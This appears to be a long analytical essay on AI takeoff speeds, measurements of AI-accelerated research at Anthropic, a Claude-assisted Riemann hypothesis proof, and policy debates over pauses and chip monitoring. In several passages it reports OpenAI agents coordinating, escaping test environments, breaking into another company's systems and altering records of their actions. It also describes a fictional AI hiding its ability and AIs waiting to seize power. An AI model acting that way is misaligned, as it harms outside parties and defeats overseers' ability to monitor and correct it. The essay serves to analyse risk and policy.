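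More recent data make code look like an even worse measure. According to the securities filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa's formula would give a researcher speed-up of 6.7. Researchers are unlikely to have become more than twice as productive from one quarter to the next, so much of the additional code probably has little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar argument in 2025, guessing that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

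### How much faster are researchers?

Measuring productivity directly would be better, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

METR (2026) has since found signs that newer AI does speed developers up, but its trial no longer measures the effect reliably. METR randomly assigns whether a developer may use AI on each task, and developers have started keeping some tasks out of the trial. One developer told METR they left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes its benefit look smaller than it is.

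Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed and value, because someone can finish many extra tasks quickly without producing much that their team needs. Kwa puts the average self-reported gain among METR's respondents at about double. At Anthropic, the median employee surveyed in March reported producing four times as much. METR found that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

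If researchers do become several times faster, overall progress will speed up by less, because they still have to share the same chips for experiments. Estimates of how much faster they would have to be to double the pace of progress differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Formula used by Kwa | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
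| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which was fourfold in its survey. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the reply is that researchers working 40 times as fast would produce much more than a doubling. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

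overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no extra chips, researchers who are 40 times as fast would make progress 7.6 times as fast, while Kwa's figure of 2.8 times would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, so it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress as researchers get faster.

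### Are the models themselves improving faster?

The most detailed evidence on capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and saw results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models have probably improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

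The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other measures also show faster progress, but not all at the same time:

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's own index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's measure of task length | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's index, with only its own models | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
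| Anthropic's index, with all developers' models | October 2025 | 1.4 times |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | No significant change by October 2026 | About the same |

Epoch AI links the changes in 2024 to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. AI could do little research on its own at that time, so the pace of capability gains can almost double without AI doing much of the research. An acceleration since 2025 therefore doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

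METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though they think other causes also mattered in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That growth helps explain why progress is fast, but it could explain the acceleration only if spending were growing faster than before.

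If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This matches what Kwa's formulas give for the second quarter. The match is encouraging because one estimate starts from test scores and the other from code, but both depend on rough guesses, so it could be partly luck.

### How sure is the twofold figure?

The 1.9 in the table has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The result depends heavily on the date chosen to separate the old trend from the new. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses an earlier set of estimates from Anthropic. The company estimated that progress became 1.86 times as fast when it put the break at its model Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it put the break at the next version, Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos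 Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, so one unusually strong model had a large effect on the higher figure.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. It is only 1.4 times when other developers' models are counted, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

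Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the results from unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, although the released models alone could be read that way. Readers outside Anthropic can't fully check this, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

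Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speedup. One indicator in that version implied a speedup of 1.97 times, by METR's calculation. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

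### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind's index rose at a steady rate even as AI took over most of the company's coding, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

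Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the company may need AI's help just to maintain its old pace. AI may also have become more useful to its researchers in the weeks between the two statements. The index is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, but both come from the company.

The difference from Anthropic may also be real. Anthropic could be using AI more effectively, or spending more of its effort on the kinds of task its index measures. It's hard to know whether the twofold speed-up is typical until someone applies the same test to both companies' unreleased models.

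### What the tests miss

Most of these capability measures use tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, extrapolated its trend, and predicted that AI could do many month-long software tasks within five years. According to some extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite, AI could do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

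The latest models can do nearly all the tasks in METR's test, so it can no longer reliably show whether the next model is slightly better or much better. In January 2026, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A few months later, it could say only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, as quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR also publishes an 80 per cent time horizon, which is much shorter and is a better guide to how long an agent can work without someone checking the result.

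Even a reliable twofold figure wouldn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself, which Naam's estimate of the loop and the estimates of r try to address. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the public report. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the first quarter of the work was. The hardest part to automate may be deciding which ideas to use the chips for, and OpenAI's agents have so far done very little of that.

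## How have the scenarios compared with events?

So far, the record supports the scenarios better on what AI can do than on how suddenly it gains those abilities. By December 2026, AI had done several of the things the scenarios describe. Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's agents had cooperated outside their instructions, and AI progress at Anthropic was, by one reading, ahead of *AI 2027*. But no AI is known to have gained its abilities in one night, as Sable does.

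### The problem that Sable chose not to solve

In the scenario, Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis but chose not to, because a proof would have drawn attention. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library checked it within a day. People will need much longer to understand it. An AI-written version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty". He is still working through the mathematics.

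The argument derives from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 points. But repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers, and Alpöge writes that finding one is something like "differentiating whole numbers".

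Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. There they chained together many theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each imitated a repeated zero. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which means a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge says Claude surprised him like this dozens of times and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

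| | Sable's night | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 hours | About six weeks |
| Hardware | 200,000 GPUs | Not disclosed |
| Human guidance during the work | None | A specialist chose the approach |
| Published work just before it | Not part of the story | A related OpenAI result |
| Outcome | Sable chose not to prove the hypothesis | Alpöge published a proof |

Fayn's *Matematikçiler gelecekten endişeli* (2026) also gives the duration as about six weeks. The timeline in Alpöge's letter runs from 6 October, when OpenAI made an announcement about Stepanov's method, to 16 November. That is 41 days, about 60 times as long as Sable's run.

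Adding more copies of Claude might not have closed that gap. By Amdahl's law, a 60-fold speed-up is possible only if less than 2 per cent of the work must be done in series, and the share was far higher for the agent teams in *Avalon-M1* on most tests. But the 41 days include time when Alpöge was asleep or thinking. An AI that needed no guidance would avoid those waits, and a better one might need fewer steps.

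The computing power is harder to compare. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous resources and hasn't said how much of them he used. Sable's night takes 3.2 million GPU-hours. Spread over 41 days, that is only about 3,250 GPUs, which a leading company could easily spare. At $2 per GPU-hour, the night would cost $6.4 million, about the same as the Navier–Stokes work at OpenAI's public prices. So Galvanic's budget is realistic, though nobody has shown that using it all in one night would work.

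In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The real proof evidently needed far less computing hardware.

### A surprise, but at the end of a climb

The proof came much earlier than almost anyone expected. A week before, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't update their numbers, but he doesn't think they really expected a proof anywhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent.

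Many earlier results led up to this surprise, so it is not good evidence of a discontinuous takeoff. In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams describes as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model solved. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that Tao called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. Anyone who followed these months would have seen AI solve harder and harder problems, even if they were bad at predicting when it would solve the next one.

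This is close to what Christiano's side of the debate expects, though AI progressed very quickly, going from its first moderately famous problem to the most famous one in exactly six months.

People may also have been closer to a proof than the forecasts suggest. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI and had shown other mathematicians a draft of more than 900 pages months earlier. He says it is far from ready and has problems. If it turns out to be right, a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI in 2026, and proving it is weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

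### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Yudkowsky responded that, for three decades, people had said that AI solving this problem, above all others, would be a warning of danger. Until AI solved it, he wrote, one could still wonder whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including "make AI better at making AI".

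He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons use about 90 per cent, so the material isn't immediately deadly. But most of the enrichment work is done by 15 per cent, and the same machines can do the rest.

The comparison depends on whether the same methods can also do the rest of the work in AI. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for naming a problem in advance, because that stops people from choosing their evidence afterwards. But people chose the Riemann hypothesis because it was famous and very hard, and naming it doesn't link number theory to AI research.

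Yudkowsky's inference also requires AI research to be testable in the way that mathematics is, where Lean can check a proof without training a model. Some AI research is, since an AI can rewrite a piece of code and measure within minutes whether it runs faster. But a new way of training large models may need a long and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. An AI that is brilliant at checkable problems would therefore speed up research on faster code more than research on training methods.

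Williams gives Yudkowsky's reading and then the opposite one, in which the skill behind the proof doesn't carry far beyond mathematics and programming. An AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI could be superhuman in mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Debugging is part of AI research and often easy to test, so these failures are a reason to doubt that success on proofs automatically carries over even to nearby work.

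### Snider's lucky order

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but disagrees that this makes disaster more likely. In his view, superhuman research has arrived before "broad real-world autonomy", meaning AI that pursues its own goals across the outside world. He calls this order lucky, since companies were trying to build both. It leaves a period in which AI is clever enough to help make later AIs safe but isn't yet too dangerous to use.

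Snider cites Claude's behavior as evidence. It worked for weeks with little supervision, produced about 175,000 Lean files and didn't break into anyone's computers to look for a solution. It also didn't persuade Alpöge to try something easier, though Snider thinks Alpöge wouldn't have noticed if it had. Snider hopes an AI that patient could work out what the billions of features inside a neural network do.

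Claude's conduct differs from Sable's in the most relevant way, because Sable's plan required it to look less capable than it was, and publishing this proof would have ruined that plan. The proof is therefore some evidence that Claude was not hiding its mathematical ability. It is much weaker evidence about Claude's aims, because an honest AI and a patient, dishonest one could both decide that the proof was worth revealing.

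Snider also says that Soares's "sharp left turn" didn't happen, because Claude kept behaving well as its abilities grew enormously. But Soares predicted trouble when an AI's abilities start working across many new fields at once. If Claude is superhuman at research and still lacks broad autonomy, as the lucky order requires, that may not have happened yet.

Two readers raised further problems in comments on the essay. One asked how research differs from real-world autonomy, other than not involving robots. The other argued that an automated safety researcher's value depends on whether there is a solution to find. If a lasting way to control a superintelligence doesn't exist, or is far harder to discover than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the same AI would still be excellent at helping to build more powerful AI. Safety research also has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so people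 could have trouble telling whether the AI's answer was right.

### One year after the book

Yudkowsky and Soares had reviewed the year two months before the proof. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), written with their colleague Duncan Sabien, they list events that resemble parts of the Sable story:

- In 2025, coding agents became able to automate software tasks that take people hours.
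- By March 2026, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability in Mythos that the review compares to a national government's.
- In May, agents began to get out of their test environments inside OpenAI, and by July some were breaking into other companies.

The second event resembles Galvanic's experience because a company trained a more capable model and got an ability it hadn't planned. But Anthropic noticed the ability and announced a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, in April, whereas Galvanic releases Sable to customers without knowing what it can do. Mythos also shows that an AI can acquire a surprising and dangerous skill without a parallel scaling law.

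The third event most closely matches Sable's cooperating copies. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents assigned to separate security tests began coordinating and broke into another company's systems. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

These agents had no shared mind and cooperated by leaving one another messages, much like the copies in the video version of the story. That supports the view that this part of the plot doesn't need parallel scaling. But the agents were less ambitious than Sable's copies, which follow a years-long plan and stay hidden throughout. According to the review, the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

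The dates in the review also matter for a fast takeoff. Agents first got loose in May, OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the company had first implied. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reacted during most of that time. A delay of two or three months is a small part of a ten-year takeoff, but a third to a half of a six-month one.

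### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than Sable's story because its events have dates. The most favourable comparison is by Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026). Greenblatt extrapolated from METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. He judged that *AI 2027* reaches the same speed-up around March 2027, which would put Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario's fictional company. Jurkovic concludes that progress in automating AI research is faster than in a scenario many people considered extreme.

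| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Record or current forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes overall progress about twice as fast | March 2027 | Probably reached at Anthropic by October 2026 |
| AI outperforms human AI researchers | September 2027 | The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Jurkovic's median is perhaps early 2028 |

Only the first row compares the scenario with something that has happened. The match is less close than it looks because METR's figure is uncertain and covers a single company.

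Even if *AI 2027* is right about the size of the speed-up, it may be wrong about how a company achieves it. In the scenario, OpenBrain has superhuman programmers by March 2027, whereas OpenAI's agents in October 2026 still needed help with more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If these weaker AIs can already double the pace of progress, the scenario underestimated how much they would help. Alternatively, METR's figure and the scenario's may measure different things.

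The group behind the scenario has revised its forecast twice. By the end of 2025, its new model put the automation of programming three to five years later than before. In November 2026, the group published an update forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, according to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the update as a response to METR's report. After 19 months, the forecast is back near the original date, but it deserves wide error bars because it has moved by years in both directions.

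Like *AI 2027*, other forecasts of fast progress look better than they did a year ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18.

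Todd predicted in March 2025 that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the models would all keep driving progress until 2028, and so far they have. This is modest evidence against the idea that progress would stall until somebody found a new kind of AI, but it isn't evidence of what such a discovery would do.

Older predictions did worse. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years of 1993, and 2023 passed without it.

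### What can a matching event confirm?

An event is evidence for a fast takeoff only to the extent that it was more likely if a fast takeoff was coming than if one was not. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 had an 80 per cent chance given a fast takeoff and a 60 per cent chance given a slow one, the proof raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 50 to 57 per cent. If the chances were 80 and 10 per cent, it would rise to 89 per cent. Most people thought the proof very unlikely, so how much it should change their estimates depends on probabilities that hardly anyone wrote down beforehand.

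A scenario also becomes more likely as its early steps come true, even if its later steps are no more likely than before. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, its overall chance rises from 11 to 33 per cent once five have happened, but each remaining step is still 80 per cent likely. Cooperating agents and a famous proof are therefore weak evidence that a night on 200,000 GPUs could transform an AI, unless all three depend on the same cause.

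Even the best-matched milestone in *AI 2027* does not show how fast a takeoff would be, because a company whose progress doubled in pace and then stayed at that pace would have fitted the scenario equally well so far. *AI 2027* takes six months to go from the doubling to a 50-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress, and another three to reach superintelligence. Counted from October 2026, those steps would fall in April and July 2027. Jurkovic considers reality ahead of the scenario but expects the rest of it to take longer, with a median for superintelligence at least half a year after July 2027.

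Christiano's economic test measures the speed of takeoff more directly, and his prediction may fail it. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of the economy that he expected to come first, even if the AIs themselves had improved smoothly.

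## How do takeoff scenarios shape the argument over risk and policy?

Takeoff scenarios shape the argument mainly through how much warning people expect to get. AI could also cause a catastrophe after gradual progress, but it is hard to be nearly certain of one without expecting a sharp break between the AIs people can study and the first superintelligence. The takeoff people expect also affects which policies they favour. If one night on a large cluster could produce a dangerous AI, governments have to limit clusters in advance, whereas they can test each new model and learn from its failures if the danger grows over years.

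### Does the case for catastrophe need a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence, or giving it goals that are safe for people, because nobody would survive a failed attempt. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, objects that this assumes today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches people nothing useful, which their book never defends. She found two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no argument that one is likely. She thinks people will get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

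In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) noticed the same gap. He could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect "such a clean break" between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could defeat humanity. Without that break, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

In a reply to Clara Collier on the LessWrong forum, Max Harms, who works at MIRI, compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. People would have one chance to deflect it, however much they had learned from launching other spacecraft. Harms thinks research on today's AIs is likewise useful but insufficient. People would learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but they still wouldn't have dealt with an AI that could succeed.

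Replying in the comments, Collier accepted that she had gone too far in saying the book needs an intelligence explosion, but she still thinks it needs a radical break of some kind. Without one, she finds the case "maybe plausible" but can't see why catastrophe would be certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't show catastrophe to be certain. He had read the book as arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, while she thought it was trying to prove that nothing could prevent this.

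They still disagree about whether there will be a clear moment when AI becomes able to take over. Collier doubts that any particular level of intelligence is enough, because some of the necessary work, such as developing biological weapons, probably requires slow experiments. She expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone.

Whether that range gives people more chances depends on how the AIs in it behave. Suppose five successive AIs would have a 1, 5, 20, 60 and 95 per cent chance of success if they tried to seize power. If they all try, there is a 75 per cent chance that people defeat the first three and can learn from each attempt. But if the AIs can judge their chances and wait until success is more likely than failure, the fourth AI makes the first attempt. A continuous increase in capability gives people useful practice only if weak AIs act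 too early or people can detect what they are planning.

Some AI agents have already misbehaved while too weak to take over the world. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, which gave researchers real failures to study. This supports Collier's argument, though a fix that works on careless agents may not work on one that waits until it could succeed.

### MacAskill and the general's army

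The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection in a review on X. He thinks the book skips the crucial period in which AIs go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. People could then use huge amounts of AI labour to align the next models. At each step, people and the existing AIs would only have to align something slightly stronger, so people would never have to align a superintelligence directly.

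Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with an example about a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army never grows suddenly, but on some day it becomes large enough for a coup. Testing the general's loyalty before that day is a poor way to predict what he will do afterwards.

The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual growth is enough to make AI safe. But it leaves out MacAskill's main point, that the testers get stronger too. In his picture, the government also receives new inspectors every day. The disagreement is then about whether people can trust the inspectors, since they are also AIs. Bensinger expects an AI to be either too weak to solve alignment or too clever to be trustworthy.

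Bensinger also wrongly thought at first that MacAskill wanted companies to race to superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he supports monitoring computing power and slowing an intelligence explosion. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 per cent. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, companies will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year, though he gives a much larger explosion a 10 to 20 per cent chance. He thinks this forecast may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some of his colleagues.

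The two sides even describe the Sable story differently. Collier reads it as the story of an AI that gains new abilities overnight. Bensinger calls it a "soft takeoff" because Sable gets stuck at around human level until late in the plot. He says the 16-hour run is based on the behaviour of OpenAI's model o3, and that AI regularly advances in steps of that size. Both descriptions are partly right, since the takeoff is discontinuous but not fast, and the jump on the first night makes Galvanic's earlier safety work fail.

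### The world before superintelligence

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the book mixes up two claims. He is sympathetic to the first, that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. The second is the book's title, which is the same claim without those two conditions.

Shlegeris says that getting from the first claim to the second requires assuming either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's or that the differences won't matter. A sudden jump would justify the first assumption, and he argued that way himself until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now depend on the second assumption, which the book hardly discusses.

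Shlegeris expects companies to have AIs much more powerful than today's for some time before superintelligence. By then, he expects researchers to have seen many of these AIs do harmful things nobody intended. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, so he finds incremental safety measures more promising than a worldwide halt. But he finds it very unclear whether every company with a dangerous model would take those opportunities competently.

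The Sable story mostly leaves this question out because the people in it respond so little. Kraus points out that Galvanic does no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He finds that implausible in a world whose AIs can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bensinger is less hopeful about how people would respond because, in his experience, researchers spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from an isolated computer, and then companies connected their strongest AIs to the internet as fast as they could.

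### How the expected takeoff affects policy

These disagreements lead to different policies because each kind of takeoff leaves a different time to act.

| Expected takeoff | When people have to act | Policies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A jump from connecting more chips, as in the Sable story | Before the large run | Limits on chips and on the size of runs |
| A jump from a new algorithm, as Byrnes expects | Before anyone finds the algorithm | Limits on research, because the AI may need very few chips |
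| A fast, continuous intelligence explosion | At its start, with measures already prepared | Reports from inside companies and a way to pause research |
| A climb over many years | Throughout | Testing, incident reports and rules that improve after each failure |

Beliefs about chips can lead someone to favour faster development. MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that speeding AI up now would be good, partly because an intelligence explosion that starts sooner would start with fewer chips and so wouldn't go as far. This applies the hardware overhang argument to policy. He says he keeps changing his mind, and speeding AI up would be a mistake if the main danger is a jump that people need time to prepare for.

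Some measures are useful whichever takeoff people expect. Bensinger argues that even people who think no slowdown will be needed should want the ability to impose one, since they might be wrong. Shlegeris considers the global halt a poor recommendation but agrees that the option to slow down later would be extremely valuable. To have that option, governments would need to know where the chips are, so people who disagree about much else support monitoring.

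### Why eight chips?

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. They present this number as a possible threshold for inspection, though some critics have described it as a ban on owning more than eight. H100s cost about $30,000 each, or $240,000 for eight, so the rule would affect few people outside companies and universities.

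A threshold of eight H100s is strangely low for preventing the Sable story. Sable uses 200,000 GPUs on its first night, and eight H100s can't hold even a tenth of its weights in memory. The low threshold makes more sense as a precaution against better software, which could let a dangerous AI run on far less hardware.

Collier lists a similar belief among the assumptions behind the book's chip proposals: that an AI's ability to improve its own code will make the amount of hardware it has largely irrelevant. But if this is true, limiting hardware won't keep anyone safe for long, which weakens the case for the proposals.

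Even without an intelligence explosion, ordinary progress in software would be a problem. Suppose training a dangerous AI would take 100,000 chips today. Software would have to become 12,500 times as efficient for eight chips to be enough. The computation needed has recently fallen by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, the improvement would take between five and 14 years.

But the limit would also slow this progress, because both experiments and AI researchers need chips. Chip limits therefore work best before the efficient software exists, when they can prevent the intelligence explosion that would create it. They would do much less once somebody had published the method. If Byrnes is right that a human-level AI could learn on one gaming GPU, a threshold of eight chips is already too high.

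A consistent plan therefore has to restrict research as well. Under one proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips to enforce the limit, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Research is much harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count, because people can share a better algorithm by email.

The economic cost is also disputed. Clara Collier wrote that the book's policies would "tank the global economy", which Harms considers unfair because ordinary growth could continue. A commenter on Harms's reply estimated that more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500 share index depends on AI, and expected the proposal to cause a market crash and perhaps a small recession. That cost is tiny if the alternative is almost certain extinction, but someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and thinks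 cheaper measures could remove most of it has more reason to try those first.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously but do not call for an immediate halt. They argue that it would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments need to prepare measures in advance and use them when the evidence emerges.

The first aim of the proposals is to show governments what is happening inside AI companies. Existing reporting rules mostly miss this because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Those figures would help economists estimate the returns to research effort, on which the case for a software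 intelligence explosion depends.

Independent evaluators could test a model before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company full time, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The paper also suggests several ways to slow an explosion down:

- Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.
- Data centres could prepare to pause particular research jobs.
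- Companies could test their most advanced AI researchers on networks with no outside connection.
- Countries could develop ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

A limit on capability gains requires a good way to measure them, and METR's main test is now too easy for the best models. The paper itself warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder among the people behind the paper. Their support matters because the rules would apply to their own employers, though they may prefer rules those employers could easily meet.

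Most of these measures suit a takeoff that lasts months. They would do little about Sable, which changes overnight. A monthly report would arrive too late, and the company has no reason to pause a run it doesn't know is dangerous. Only a rule that covered runs of that size, or required an isolated network and close supervision in advance, would apply that night.

### Why a pause could weaken over time

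The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and proposes a pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Life would still change enormously, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

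*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens to such a pause if the countries keep adding chips. In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead when both stop. The follower had been getting 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but these run out as it closes the gap. If it cheated on the first day, it would therefore need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

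Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more of it and catches up sooner, even though neither country's AI has improved in the meantime. The leader then has less time to discover the secret project and respond.

For the agreement to last, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive and cheap enough that both countries prefer it to a race. The first condition is

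monitoring rate ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

where C, R and T are what a country gains from cooperating, racing and cheating successfully, and w is the time the other country has to respond. The monitoring rate is how often, on average, inspectors would discover a secret project. A rate of 0.05 a month means once in 20 months.

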